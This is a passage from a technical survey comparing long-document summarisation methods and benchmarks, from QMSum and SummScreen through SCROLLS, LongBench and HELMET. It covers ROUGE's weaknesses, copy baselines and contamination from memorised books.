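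BART scored only 0.4 points higher with the passages marked by annotators than with those chosen by the locator. HMNet gained 3.8 points from the same change, which suggests that finding the right passage is still a problem. BART probably gained less because its input is truncated. A marked passage can be longer than 2,048 tokens, especially if the query concerns the whole meeting, and BART would then lose the end of it.

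Zhong and colleagues also had people rate 100 queries from 1 to 3 for how hard it was to locate the information and how hard it was to organise it into a summary. The last column gives the model's ROUGE-L for each type of query.

| What the query asks about | Queries | Difficulty of locating | Difficulty of organising | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between several people | 40 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
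| One person's opinion | 22 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 27.0 |
| A conclusion or decision | 19 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| The whole meeting or topic | 12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 30.9 |
| A reason | 7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 24.9 |

The model scored low on queries about decisions, even though the relevant information was fairly easy to find. Better selection alone would probably not help much with these queries, because the hard part is working out what the group finally agreed on. The figures for queries about reasons are uncertain because there were only seven such queries.

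### Selecting lines from a television script

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the two parts of SummScreen, ForeverDreaming and TV MegaSite. Their hybrid models first select lines from a transcript, then pass them to BART-large, which writes the recap. In the oracle version, the selection uses the reference recap:

1. For each sentence of the recap, the program finds the three most similar lines in the transcript. It measures similarity with BM25, a formula from search engines that gives more weight to rare words.
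2. It adds neighbouring lines for context.
3. It adds one more line, which it finds by using the whole recap as the search query.

This reduces the average ForeverDreaming transcript from about 7,600 tokens to 1,139. No reference summary is available when a system is in real use, so Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which lines the oracle would select. Comparing the two hybrids shows how much a better selection could improve the summaries.

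ROUGE treats a character's name like any other word. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced four scores for whether a recap mentions the right people:

- character precision = characters named in both recaps / characters named in the model's recap
- character recall = characters named in both recaps / characters named in the reference
- relation precision and relation recall = the same two fractions for pairs of characters who appear in one sentence

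In the *Big Bang Theory* recap, Sheldon and Leonard enjoy a board game until Amy and Penny complain, all in one sentence. If a model generates "Sheldon and Leonard play a game with Howard," two of its three characters match the four in the reference, so character precision is 67% and recall is 50%. The model's sentence contains three pairs of characters and the reference has six, but they share only Sheldon and Leonard, so relation precision is 33% and recall is 17%. The average of the four scores is 42%.

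| Model | ForeverDreaming, ROUGE-1 | ForeverDreaming, characters | TV MegaSite, ROUGE-1 | TV MegaSite, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, no selection | 25.9 | 32.8 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Hybrid, predicted lines | 25.3 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 55.5 |
| Hybrid, oracle lines | 26.4 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

On ForeverDreaming, oracle selection raised ROUGE-1 by 1.1 points and the average character score by 7.0, largely because the two measures are scaled differently. Character recall rose from 51.4% to 57.8%. A reference names about six characters, so the oracle version named roughly one more correct character in every three recaps. One extra correct name in a 114-word recap adds about 0.9 points to ROUGE-1, so one in every three recaps raises the average by only 0.3.

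Part of that improvement may also come from the reference. A search for a sentence about Penny favours lines that contain her name, and every line of dialogue in a transcript starts with the speaker's name. The selected text therefore tends to feature the characters in the reference recap, which gives BART information that no real selector could provide.

On TV MegaSite, better selection did raise ROUGE-1, by 3.3 points, but the oracle hybrid still scored slightly below the Longformer model, which had no selection step. The oracle selected an average of 3,253 tokens from these soap operas, because their recaps are longer, and BART could read only 1,024 of those tokens. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much good selection can help.

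An episode of the crime series *Bones* shows how the choice of lines affects a summary's content. In the reference summary, the investigators identify the remains of two witches, one from the Salem trials and one a modern Wiccan. The Longformer model's recap is a vague and repetitive account of a murder investigation. The hybrid with predicted lines describes a 40-year-old woman buried in a quarry but does not mention Wicca. The oracle hybrid mentions both Wicca and the Salem trials, but it also invents a couple's difficulties adjusting to city life.

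A small training set was not the main obstacle. When Chen and colleagues added the TV MegaSite episodes to the oracle hybrid's training data, its average on ROUGE and a similar word-matching score rose only from 16.5 to 16.9 on ForeverDreaming, while its character average rose from 47.3 to 50.1. The added episodes came from soap operas, which differ from the ForeverDreaming shows, so more episodes of shows like those in ForeverDreaming could have helped more.

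### Ranking paragraph summaries

Dividing a text into parts lets the summariser read all of it, though only one part at a time, whereas selection leaves most of it unread. Kryściński and colleagues used a simple form of division, called generate-and-rank, as their baseline for BookSum's chapters and books. They fine-tuned models on paragraphs, had them summarise every paragraph of a chapter or book, and joined the summaries with the highest model confidence. They chose how many to keep based on the usual length of the reference summaries.

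This means keeping roughly 12 of 32 paragraph summaries for an average chapter and about 28 of 700 for an average book, so the final book summary draws on around 4% of the paragraphs. A model is confident in a sentence when it can easily predict each word, which has little to do with whether the event described matters to the plot. The method could therefore rank a routine sentence about a character arriving home above an unusual one about a murder.

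Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries may be incoherent, repeat content or include unimportant details. With T5, the method still scored 39.9 for books on ROUGE-1, which ignores word order and so hardly penalises incoherence.

### Summarising the summaries

A better way to combine the parts is to summarise them again. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, did this with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that could take in 2,048 tokens:

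1. A program cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarises each passage, generally making it 5 to 10 times shorter. It also sees as many summaries of earlier passages as fit into its window.
3. The program joins neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises them in turn.
4. The process repeats until one summary of the whole book remains.

At this rate, three rounds would shrink an average BookSum book from 139,000 tokens to between 140 and 1,100 tokens. The method can handle a book of any length, since a longer book only adds passages and perhaps another round. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two model summaries. They judged each step only against the text the model had received, so they didn't need to read a whole book.

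On BookSum's books, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.2 on ROUGE-1. Fine-tuned T5 with generate-and-rank, which had 11 billion parameters, scored 39.5 (39.9 in the current version of the BookSum paper). Much of GPT-3's advantage probably came from its size, because a version with 6 billion parameters scored 36.8 with the recursive method. Wu and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-3's training data included BookSum material.

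The final summaries were much shorter than BookSum's references, so Wu and colleagues submitted the summaries from one level below, joined together. ROUGE therefore measured how well the model summarised large sections of a book, but not the last step, in which it combined those summaries into one account.

Summarising a text in separate passages has several weaknesses. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A model may also omit a detail from a mystery novel because it seems trivial before the solution reveals its importance. Gradual developments can be lost too. If growing resentment shows only in small remarks, each may be too minor for a passage summary, even though together they form a major theme.

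Errors from each round also carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues report that the final summaries often read like a list of events. Just changing where the program cut the book produced noticeably different summaries.

### Merging and updating

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of summarising a book part by part without further training the model. Merging follows the recursive method but uses a written instruction instead of training. In updating, the model reads the book in order and keeps one running summary, adding what is new after each part and shortening the summary if it has become too long.

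BooookScore does not use BookSum because many models have its books and reference summaries in their training data. GPT-4 could complete several of the reference summaries from their opening words. The paper instead uses 100 purchased, recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens, for which no summaries were found online.

ROUGE requires reference summaries, which were not available. The score used instead is the percentage of sentences in a summary in which GPT-4 finds no coherence problem, such as an unexplained character, a missing motive or a sudden jump in time. Human annotators agreed with 78% of the problems GPT-4 reported and 80% of those reported by other annotators.

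| Model | Tokens per part | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |

Larger parts made almost no difference to merging but raised Claude 2's score for updating by 12.3 points. An average book has 93 parts of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so the model updates the summary twice instead of 92 times. In each update, the model adds, drops and rearranges material, and it can lose an explanation that a later sentence depends on.

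This is evidence that reading more text at once makes a summary more coherent, but the score does not measure whether the summary covers the book, because GPT-4 is given only the summary. A coherent summary can still omit major parts of the story. When Claude 2 read *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, in parts of 88,000 tokens, its summary left out the first generation's whole story and concentrated on the end.

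More coherent summaries can contain less detail. In comparisons of GPT-4's summaries, annotators preferred the updated version's level of detail 83% of the time and the merged version's 11% of the time. They preferred the merged version's structure 59% of the time and the updated version's 35% of the time. Overall, they preferred the merged version by only 54% to 44%.

### Whole and divided texts compared

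By 2025, models could take in more than 100,000 tokens, so researchers could compare a divided text with a whole one. Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, tested both with Mistral Large, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. Their divided method, also called NexusSum, has three stages:

1. The model rewrites dialogue as third-person narration, eight scenes at a time.
2. It summarises each group of eight scenes, and the program joins the results into a draft.
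3. The program splits the draft into small groups of sentences, and the model shortens each group. This repeats up to ten times, and the program keeps the last version that is still above a target length.

Kim and Kim report BERTScore, which compares words using vectors that represent their meaning, so a paraphrase can count as a match. MovieSum and MENSA are datasets of film scripts.

| Dataset | Average source in tokens | Whole text | NexusSum |
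|---|---|---|---|
| BookSum, books | 158,645 | 46.4 | 70.7 |
| MovieSum | 42,999 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| MENSA | 39,808 | 54.8 | 65.7 |
| SummScreenFD | 9,464 | 57.2 | 61.6 |

The divided method led on all four datasets, by 24.3 points on BookSum and 4.4 on SummScreenFD. The BookSum result needs the most caution, partly because the comparison covers only 17 books. The books also average almost 159,000 tokens, so some may not have fitted into the context window, and Kim and Kim mention truncation as a problem for models that receive the whole text. SummScreenFD's television transcripts are short enough to fit, so truncation can't explain the lead there.

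NexusSum also controls the length of its summaries, while the whole-text version relies on a single instruction. A summary that is too short cannot cover everything in a long reference, so the comparison tests the combined effect of dividing the text and controlling summary length.

Results for parts of the method on MENSA help to separate the effects. Rewriting the dialogue and then summarising the whole script at once scored 57.3, while summarising the rewritten script in groups of scenes scored 62.1. The two versions differ mainly in this division, so the 4.9-point gain is the closest estimate of its effect. Some of the gain still comes from length, since joining many short summaries tends to produce a longer text than writing a single one. Adding the compression stage raised the score by another 3.6 points.

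Fine-tuning can offset the advantage on shorter texts. On SummScreenFD, NexusSum scores 61.6, the same as BART-large with gradient caching, in which the decoder attends to the entire transcript. BART-large has 406 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as Mistral Large, but it had learned the usual length and style of a recap from the training set. On BookSum's books, where it had far fewer training examples and much longer sources, it scored 54.4 to NexusSum's 70.7.

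## Model rankings on shared test suites

Kim and Kim could compare NexusSum with BART-large because both had scores for the same episodes on the same measure. Until 2022, developers of long-text models seldom had such comparable results. Many reported perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. According to *SCROLLS*, perplexity depends mostly on nearby text, and hiding distant tokens can even improve it. Others used Long Range Arena, a set of five classification tasks, only two of which involve natural language, with texts of fewer than 1,000 words. A third group tested models on summarising scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed, which is weak evidence of how well a model summarises meetings or television scripts.

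### Seven tasks and one average

*SCROLLS* converts seven datasets to one format and scores all submissions with the same program. Besides GovReport, SummScreenFD and QMSum, it includes three question-answering datasets and one classification task. The final score is the plain average of the seven results. The table compares two of the first models tested on it, using the geometric mean of the three ROUGE scores for each summarisation dataset.

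| Dataset | Task | BART, 1,024 tokens | LED, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Summarise a report | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| SummScreenFD | Summarise an episode | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| QMSum | Summarise part of a meeting | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Qasper | Answer questions about a research paper | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| NarrativeQA | Answer questions about a book or film script | 15.4 | 18.5 |
| QuALITY | Answer multiple-choice questions about a story or article | 26.0 | 25.8 |
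| ContractNLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a contract | 77.4 | 71.5 |
| Average | | 29.0 | 29.2 |

LED ranks first, with an average score only 0.15 points above BART's. Its 7.8-point lead on GovReport almost disappears in the average, mainly because BART scores 5.9 points higher on ContractNLI, which involves classifying statements about contracts. Without that task, LED would lead by more than a point. The average reflects this particular mix of tasks, so comparing the models on summarisation requires the separate task scores.

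Before scoring any models, *SCROLLS* removed the 64 GovReport items, dropped 63 very short papers from Qasper, and deleted licence notices and web code from the NarrativeQA books. The 64 items are 0.3% of GovReport, so removing them can hardly affect a model's score.

Because the suite's test answers are private, developers cannot score their own models in different ways. However, researchers had already released the original datasets with their test summaries, so the answers are not really secret, and the web text used to train a model may include them.

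### Ten tasks without training data

In 2023, Shaham and colleagues adapted the suite for general-purpose models that follow written instructions, calling the new version *ZeroSCROLLS*. It has test sets and small validation sets but no training data, and each task has at most 500 test examples to limit the cost. It drops ContractNLI and adds four tasks, including SQuALITY, in which a model summarises a story in answer to a question, and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. In a third, SpaceDigest, a model reads 50 hotel reviews and estimates the percentage that are positive.

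In the fourth new task, BookSumSort, a model receives the chapter summaries of a book from BookSum in random order and has to put them back in sequence. Shaham and colleagues selected the summaries of 125 books and removed clues such as "Chapter 8 begins with". They shuffled each set four times, which gave 500 examples averaging 18.8 summaries each.

The score is the percentage of chapter pairs in the right order. Suppose a book has four chapters and a model answers 3, 1, 2, 4. It has reversed two of the six pairs (1 and 3, and 2 and 3), so it scores 67. A random order scores 50 on average, and an answer that leaves out a chapter or lists one twice scores 0.

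GPT-4 scored 60.5, and no other model did better than chance. ChatGPT scored 49.8 and Claude 1.3 scored 47.4. The best open model scored 16.4, which suggests that many of the open models' answers were not valid orderings. Input limits also affected the scores. An average example has 6,840 words, too many for ChatGPT's window of 4,096 tokens, so the model had to guess where the missing chapters belonged. Claude scored 37.6 with a similar limit.

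BookSumSort's advantage over ROUGE is that it doesn't depend on wording. But a model could order the chapters of a famous novel from memory, without comparing the summaries. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete some BookSum references from their opening words.

### Fine-tuned CoLT5 against zero-shot GPT-4

Shaham and colleagues also compared the zero-shot models with CoLT5, which had the best results on *SCROLLS* at the time. CoLT5 saves computation by using less of it on less important tokens, and its developers had fine-tuned it separately on each dataset.

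| Model | Training on the dataset | GovReport | SummScreenFD | QMSum | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLT5 | Yes | 41.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 | No | 26.3 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 89.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | No | 24.2 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 84.8 |
| ChatGPT | No | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 66.6 |
| Flan-UL2 | No | 16.1 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 75.6 |

CoLT5 led on all three summarisation datasets, beating GPT-4 by 14.7 points on GovReport, 2.7 on SummScreenFD and 4.0 on QMSum. On QuALITY, GPT-4 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as CoLT5. CoLT5 would be unlikely to do so badly on QuALITY if it understood long texts much better than GPT-4, so its lead in summarisation probably has another cause.

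Shaham and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' lead to training examples, from which a model learns the peculiarities of each dataset. Length is the clearest case. The zero-shot models wrote GovReport summaries that were too short, while Claude's answers on QMSum and Flan-UL2's recaps on SummScreenFD were too long. The QMSum instruction specifies only "one or more sentences", but a fine-tuned model has seen more than a thousand examples of the expected answer.

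CoLT5 could also take 16,384 tokens of input, twice as many as GPT-4. The longer input probably explains little of the gap on GovReport, since doubling Claude's input from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raised its score there by only 1.2 points.

The question-answering results show that format can distort a ranking. On NarrativeQA, GPT-4 scored 5 points below Claude on word overlap. The instruction asked for a single phrase if possible, and in a sample of 200 answers Claude complied 191 times and GPT-4 only 71 times. When Shaham and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and ignored the format, GPT-4 was right more often. They did not check the summaries this way, so it is unknown how much of the gap in summarisation comes from format.

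### LongBench and its narrow range of scores

In *LongBench*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) combined 21 datasets in English and Chinese, including 200 examples each from GovReport and QMSum but none from SummScreenFD or BookSum. They took examples from the test sets because a model might have trained on the rest. If a text was too long, they cut its middle, since the instruction or question may be at either end.

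The summarisation score is ROUGE-L alone, so it is not comparable with the geometric means in *SCROLLS*. The last column of the table shows a different kind of task, in which a model has to identify which of 30 Wikipedia passages a summary describes.

| Model | Window in tokens | GovReport | QMSum | Finding the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 32,000 | 32.4 | 24.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 16,000 | 29.5 | 23.4 | 71.0 |
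| Vicuna-7B-16k | 16,000 | 27.9 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 27.3 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

Llama 2 could process less than half of an average GovReport report, yet it scored only 2.2 points below GPT-3.5 on GovReport, compared with 61 points below on the passage task. The GovReport ranking of the two models is plausible, but the gap is so small that a different instruction might reverse the order.

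Scores on the two datasets have also risen little since then. In the cache experiments that Gu and colleagues published in 2026, Qwen3-8B with its full cache scored 33.6 on GovReport and 24.5 on QMSum. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a model of similar size, had come within 1.2 points of both results three years earlier.

### Why later suites changed the task or the score

Such a narrow range could mean that the models summarise about equally well, or that ROUGE misses the differences. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the second explanation in *HELMET*, a suite for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

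The median GovReport source in *ZeroSCROLLS* has about 12,000 tokens and the longest about 33,000, too short to test the models of 2024 near their context limits. *HELMET* instead uses collections of legal documents, with a median of 90,000 tokens, and novels, with a median of 154,000. The characters in the novels have been renamed, which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it remembers of a famous book.

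They also replaced ROUGE with a score that uses GPT-4o to compare content:

1. Split the reference summary into single claims. GPT-4o checks which of them the model's summary supports, and their share is the recall.
2. GPT-4o checks which sentences of the model's summary the reference supports. Their share is the precision.
3. Combine the two as F1, and multiply the result by 1 if the summary is fluent or by 0 if it is incoherent or repetitive.

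If a summary supports four of ten claims and the reference supports three of the summary's five sentences, recall is 40%, precision is 60% and the score is 48. The next table gives both scores for summaries of novels at an input length of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Score based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.4 | 3.1 |

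By ROUGE-L, a model with one billion parameters is almost as good as GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 8B is slightly better. The second score separates all three clearly. It also shows a benefit from reading more of the book. GPT-4o's score rose from 13.6 with 8,000 tokens to 32.9 with 128,000, while its ROUGE-L rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. However, GPT-4o judges its own summaries here, which could inflate its score. The score still depends on the reference, so a correct sentence about an event the reference omits lowers precision.

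Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) dropped summarisation from *LongBench v2* because they consider ROUGE unreliable, and scoring by another model expensive and possibly biased. Their suite has 503 multiple-choice questions, each with a single correct answer. They sent a question back for revision if three models all answered it correctly or if a human reviewer could solve it within three minutes. Government reports are still the source material for 41 of the questions. The multiple-choice format makes scoring simple, but a model no longer has to decide what in a report is important, which is a large part of summarising it.

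*LongBench Pro* (2026), another successor, has 1,500 examples of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and uses a separate metric for each task. *MiniLongBench* (2025) builds on the original suite but takes less compute to run.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The newest results on GovReport and QMSum come mostly from papers that test a method on small models. The scores that Mei and colleagues report for Qwen3 without their added memory can be roughly compared with scores from 2023. In the "reasoning" columns, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

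| Model | GovReport | GovReport, reasoning | QMSum | QMSum, reasoning | QuALITY | QuALITY, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.2 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.8 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 40.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 90.5 | 71.8 |

Qwen3-8B answers slightly more QuALITY questions correctly than GPT-4 did in 2023, but its GovReport score is nearly 4 points lower and its QMSum score is less than half of GPT-4's. It also does worse than the 4B model on both summarisation datasets. Reasoning lowered the GovReport score at every model size. Differences in the length and format of the summaries are a more likely cause of these results than differences in how well the models read, although Mei and colleagues do not report output lengths.

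*ReSUM* (2026) presents a method for query-based summarisation that uses several cooperating models. It also reports zero-shot ROUGE scores of 27, 6 and 17 on QMSum for a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters. Their geometric mean is about 14, well above the 8.8 for Qwen3-8B, though the Llama model is less than half the size. The two papers may use different instructions and scoring software, so their figures do not establish which model is better. *ReSUM* reports the highest ROUGE scores for its own method, ahead of fine-tuned and retrieval-based systems.

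*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested four OpenAI models on 100 BookSum examples. The sources average 3,524 tokens, so they are passages or chapters rather than whole books. GPT-4.1 wrote summaries directly and with eight reasoning methods, while o1, o3 and GPT-5 reason internally before they answer. The table gives the mean of the three ROUGE scores for some of the systems.

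| System | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, directly | 17.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1, writing a plan first | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1, revising its draft | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| o1 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| o3 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 17.4 | 18.2 |

Without examples, the four models score within 0.6 points of one another when summarising directly, which is too close to rank them on 100 texts. Adding two examples to the instruction raised GPT-4.1's score by 1.8 points and the score for step-by-step reasoning by 4.4. This fits the explanation Shaham and colleagues gave in 2023, since two examples can show a model the expected length and style but can hardly improve its comprehension of novels. Scores for o1 and o3 fell slightly, so the examples do not help every model.

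The ranking also depends on what the score measures. Across the eight datasets that Yuan and Zhang used, systems whose summaries were closer in meaning to the references tended to do worse on an automatic check of consistency with the source (a correlation of −0.69). GPT-5 had the best average on that check but one of the lowest averages for similarity to the references.

On whole books, fine-tuned models still outperform models given a single zero-shot instruction. In Kim and Kim's collected results, GPT-4o has a BERTScore of 47.2 on BookSum, while Unlimiformer, a fine-tuned version of BART with only 139 million parameters, has 51.5. The average book is longer than GPT-4o's context window, so truncation may explain part of this difference. By the geometric mean of ROUGE, NexusSum narrowly beat a method built on Claude 3 Opus that also divides the text, 18.3 to 17.5. Kim and Kim also report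 the most recent SummScreenFD result covered here, the tie between NexusSum and fine-tuned BART-large.

### What developers report for new models

By 2024, the leading developers were not using these datasets to present their models. Yen and colleagues reviewed the long-text tests reported for models of that period and found only synthetic tests, such as retrieving a sentence hidden in a long text, for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Some other developers added a few datasets of their own choice, which made their models hard to compare.

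The evidence for 2026 is less direct but points the same way. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, but uses none of the four datasets. Its five datasets include very long documents, groups of related articles and legal texts in 24 languages, and its evaluation relies on human ratings, judgements by other models and fact-checking programs. Researchers still use GovReport, QMSum and BookSum when they need a familiar test for a new method. It is unclear whether a 2026 flagship model would still trail CoLT5 on GovReport, because none of these studies tested one on it.

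## Scores earned without reading the whole document

A GovReport score of 26 or 41 is hard to interpret without knowing what a program with no understanding of the document would score. Researchers have tested programs that copy part of the source or reuse another document's summary. BookSum and SummScreenFD allow a third shortcut, because a language model's training data may include the story and its summary.

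### Copying part of the source

One baseline in *SCROLLS* copies the opening of each document. It calculates the average ratio of summary length to source length in the training data, then outputs that fraction of the test document. For an average GovReport report, this is roughly the first 500 words. For the zero-shot version of the suite, Shaham and colleagues used a passage from a random place in the source, taking 500 words for GovReport, 200 for SummScreenFD and 50 for QMSum.

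| Method | Measure | GovReport | SummScreenFD | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the source | ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 19.6 | 14.2 |
| BART, fine-tuned, 1,024 tokens | ROUGE-1 | 47.9 | 27.2 | 30.2 |
| Random passage | Geometric mean | 22.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| ChatGPT (2023), zero-shot | Geometric mean | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.6 |

On GovReport, copying the opening scored only 2.6 points below BART. It did better than BART limited to 256 tokens of input (41.9) and LED limited to 1,024 (40.9). The random passage outscored ChatGPT and four of the other six models that Shaham and colleagues tested. But ChatGPT correctly answered 67% of QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, compared with 27% for guessing, so it could make use of a long text.

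Shared vocabulary explains much of the copied text's score. If common words such as "the", "of" and "and" made up a fifth of both a 500-word passage and a 500-word reference, in the same proportions, they alone would give the passage a ROUGE-1 score of 20. A passage from the report is also likely to name the agency and its programmes, and GovReport's references often reuse whole phrases from the report. On ROUGE-2, the copied opening scored 17.9 and BART scored 18.6.

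Length explains much of the random passage's lead over ChatGPT. The passage has about as many words as an average reference, while all the zero-shot models wrote summaries that were too short. In an invented example, a 200-word summary shares 140 words with a 490-word reference, so its precision is 70%, its recall is 29% and its ROUGE-1 score is 40.6. A 500-word passage that shares 225 words with the same reference has lower precision (45%) but higher recall (46%), and it scores 45.5.

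These results differ from those on news articles, whose first three sentences score well because they contain the main facts. On GovReport, copying the opening gives a geometric mean of 25.6, only 3 points more than copying a random passage, so most of the score doesn't depend on which part of the report is copied. The two figures come from slightly different sets of reports.

Copying works much worse on the other two datasets, where the source is speech and the summary is a written account of it. On QMSum, the copied opening of about 70 words presumably includes the query, which comes before the transcript, but its score is still less than half of BART's. On SummScreenFD, the random passage is twice as long as an average recap, which lowers its precision. The copied opening is about the right length but does little better, with a geometric mean of 7.3.

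A program that copies the opening of each GovReport document scores 45.3 ROUGE-1. LED with 16,384 tokens of input scored 56.2, and the 10.9-point difference is a better indication of the model's contribution than its full score.

### Reusing another episode's recap

For SummScreen, Chen and colleagues tested a program that uses the search formula BM25 to find the training transcript most similar to the test transcript, then returns that training episode's recap unchanged. On the ForeverDreaming episodes, this scored 31.3 on ROUGE-1, while the Longformer model, which generated a new recap from the test transcript, scored 25.9.

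The shortcut works because most shows appear in both the training and test data, so the search can often find another episode of the same show. The reference recap for the *Bones* episode about the two witches names Booth, Brennan, Hodgins and Angela, and describes the discovery of human remains and an investigation. A recap of another *Bones* episode would probably share several of these names and some murder-case vocabulary. It would also be fluent and about the right length, whereas the Longformer model's recap was repetitive and partly ungrammatical.

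The copied recaps scored 6 points higher on ROUGE-1 than the hybrid model, which summarises only selected lines, but they describe the wrong events. Chen and colleagues rated from 1 to 5 how well the actions in a recap matched those in the reference, regardless of who performed them. The copied recaps averaged 1.6, compared with 2.3 for the hybrid. The two methods were almost equal, at 2.1 and 2.0, on whether the recap connected the same characters as the reference.

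Chen and colleagues also created a version of the dataset that replaces characters' names with random codes. A character has a different code in each episode, so a model cannot learn what a character such as Sheldon usually does. The character score in the table is the average of Chen and colleagues' four character measures.

| Method | ROUGE-1, names | ROUGE-1, codes | Characters, names | Characters, codes |
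|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap of a similar episode | 31.3 | 26.2 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Longformer | 25.9 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 45.3 |

When codes replace names, the Longformer model scores higher than the copied recap. The copied recap loses points because its codes no longer match the reference, and perhaps also because the search finds fewer episodes of the same show. It still scores within 2.4 ROUGE-1 points of the Longformer model, so recaps must share a good deal of wording even without the names.

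Codes can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to the plot. With codes, the hybrid model's character score fell from 41.5 to 3.7, and Chen and colleagues suspect the dataset was too small for a model to learn to handle them. Adding the soap operas from TV MegaSite to the training data raised the character score of the oracle hybrid, which uses the reference to select lines, from 11.3 to 52.9.

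The soap opera results are further evidence that models rely on a familiar cast. The oracle hybrid had the same overall character score whether it was trained on names or codes. When Chen and colleagues left out the most common fifth of each show's characters, the model scored 25.5 with codes and 19.1 with names. Training on names apparently made the model favour regular characters over guests.

Later models have scored higher than the copied recap. BART-large trained with gradient caching reached 37.2 on ROUGE-1, though the scoring software may differ. Researchers who report a good SummScreenFD result should still include the copied-recap baseline, because a fine-tuned model has learned from the same recaps.

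### Summaries written from memory

A zero-shot model hasn't been deliberately trained on a benchmark's examples, but its training data may still contain test material, which researchers call contamination. BookSum's novels and study guides and SummScreenFD's recaps all come from public websites. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that several of BookSum's held-out books, including *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, were among those that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had memorised best.

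*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of contamination by adding test examples to the training data. In one summarisation experiment, a model fine-tuned on clean data scored 27.2 on ROUGE-1. With the same fine-tuning, it scored 29.8 if it had seen the test examples word for word in pre-training. Fine-tuning on the test examples raised the score to 33.6. Pre-training exposure raised the three ROUGE scores by an average of 2.0 points, more than three times the spread among GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and GPT-5 on BookSum.

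Kim and Kim looked for signs of contamination in Mistral Large, the model behind NexusSum, by comparing its zero-shot summaries with the references. The summaries and references shared 2.0% of four-word sequences on BookSum and 0.66% on SummScreenFD. For eight-word sequences, the shares were 0.15% and 0.02%. The researchers concluded that contamination was negligible.

This is good evidence that the model was not reproducing the references from memory. But the test would not detect a model that had learned a novel's plot without memorising a study guide's wording. The model may also have memorised a reference without being prompted to reproduce it. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete several BookSum references from their opening words, which is a more direct sign of contamination.

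*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested how well models can summarise books from memory. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B, received only the title and author of 50 famous books and wrote a detailed plot summary of each. Their summaries had ROUGE-1 scores of around 50 when compared with those on SparkNotes, one of the study guides that BookSum uses.

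For comparison, GPT-3 scored 43.2 on BookSum's books with the recursive method, which processes the whole text. The two figures show that a model can get a respectable ROUGE score on a famous book without being given any of its text. They do not prove that summarising from memory works better than summarising from the text, because they come from different books and references.

The summaries from memory contained many mistakes. The six models also graded one another's summaries from 1 to 10 by comparing them with SparkNotes. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, 7.5. Llama's summary of *Brave New World* invented an ending and left out Mustapha Mond, one of the main characters. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave *The Man in the High Castle* a plot about an amateur scientist with a time machine, which Coronado-Blázquez attributes to confusion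 with the television series.

### Reading compared with remembering

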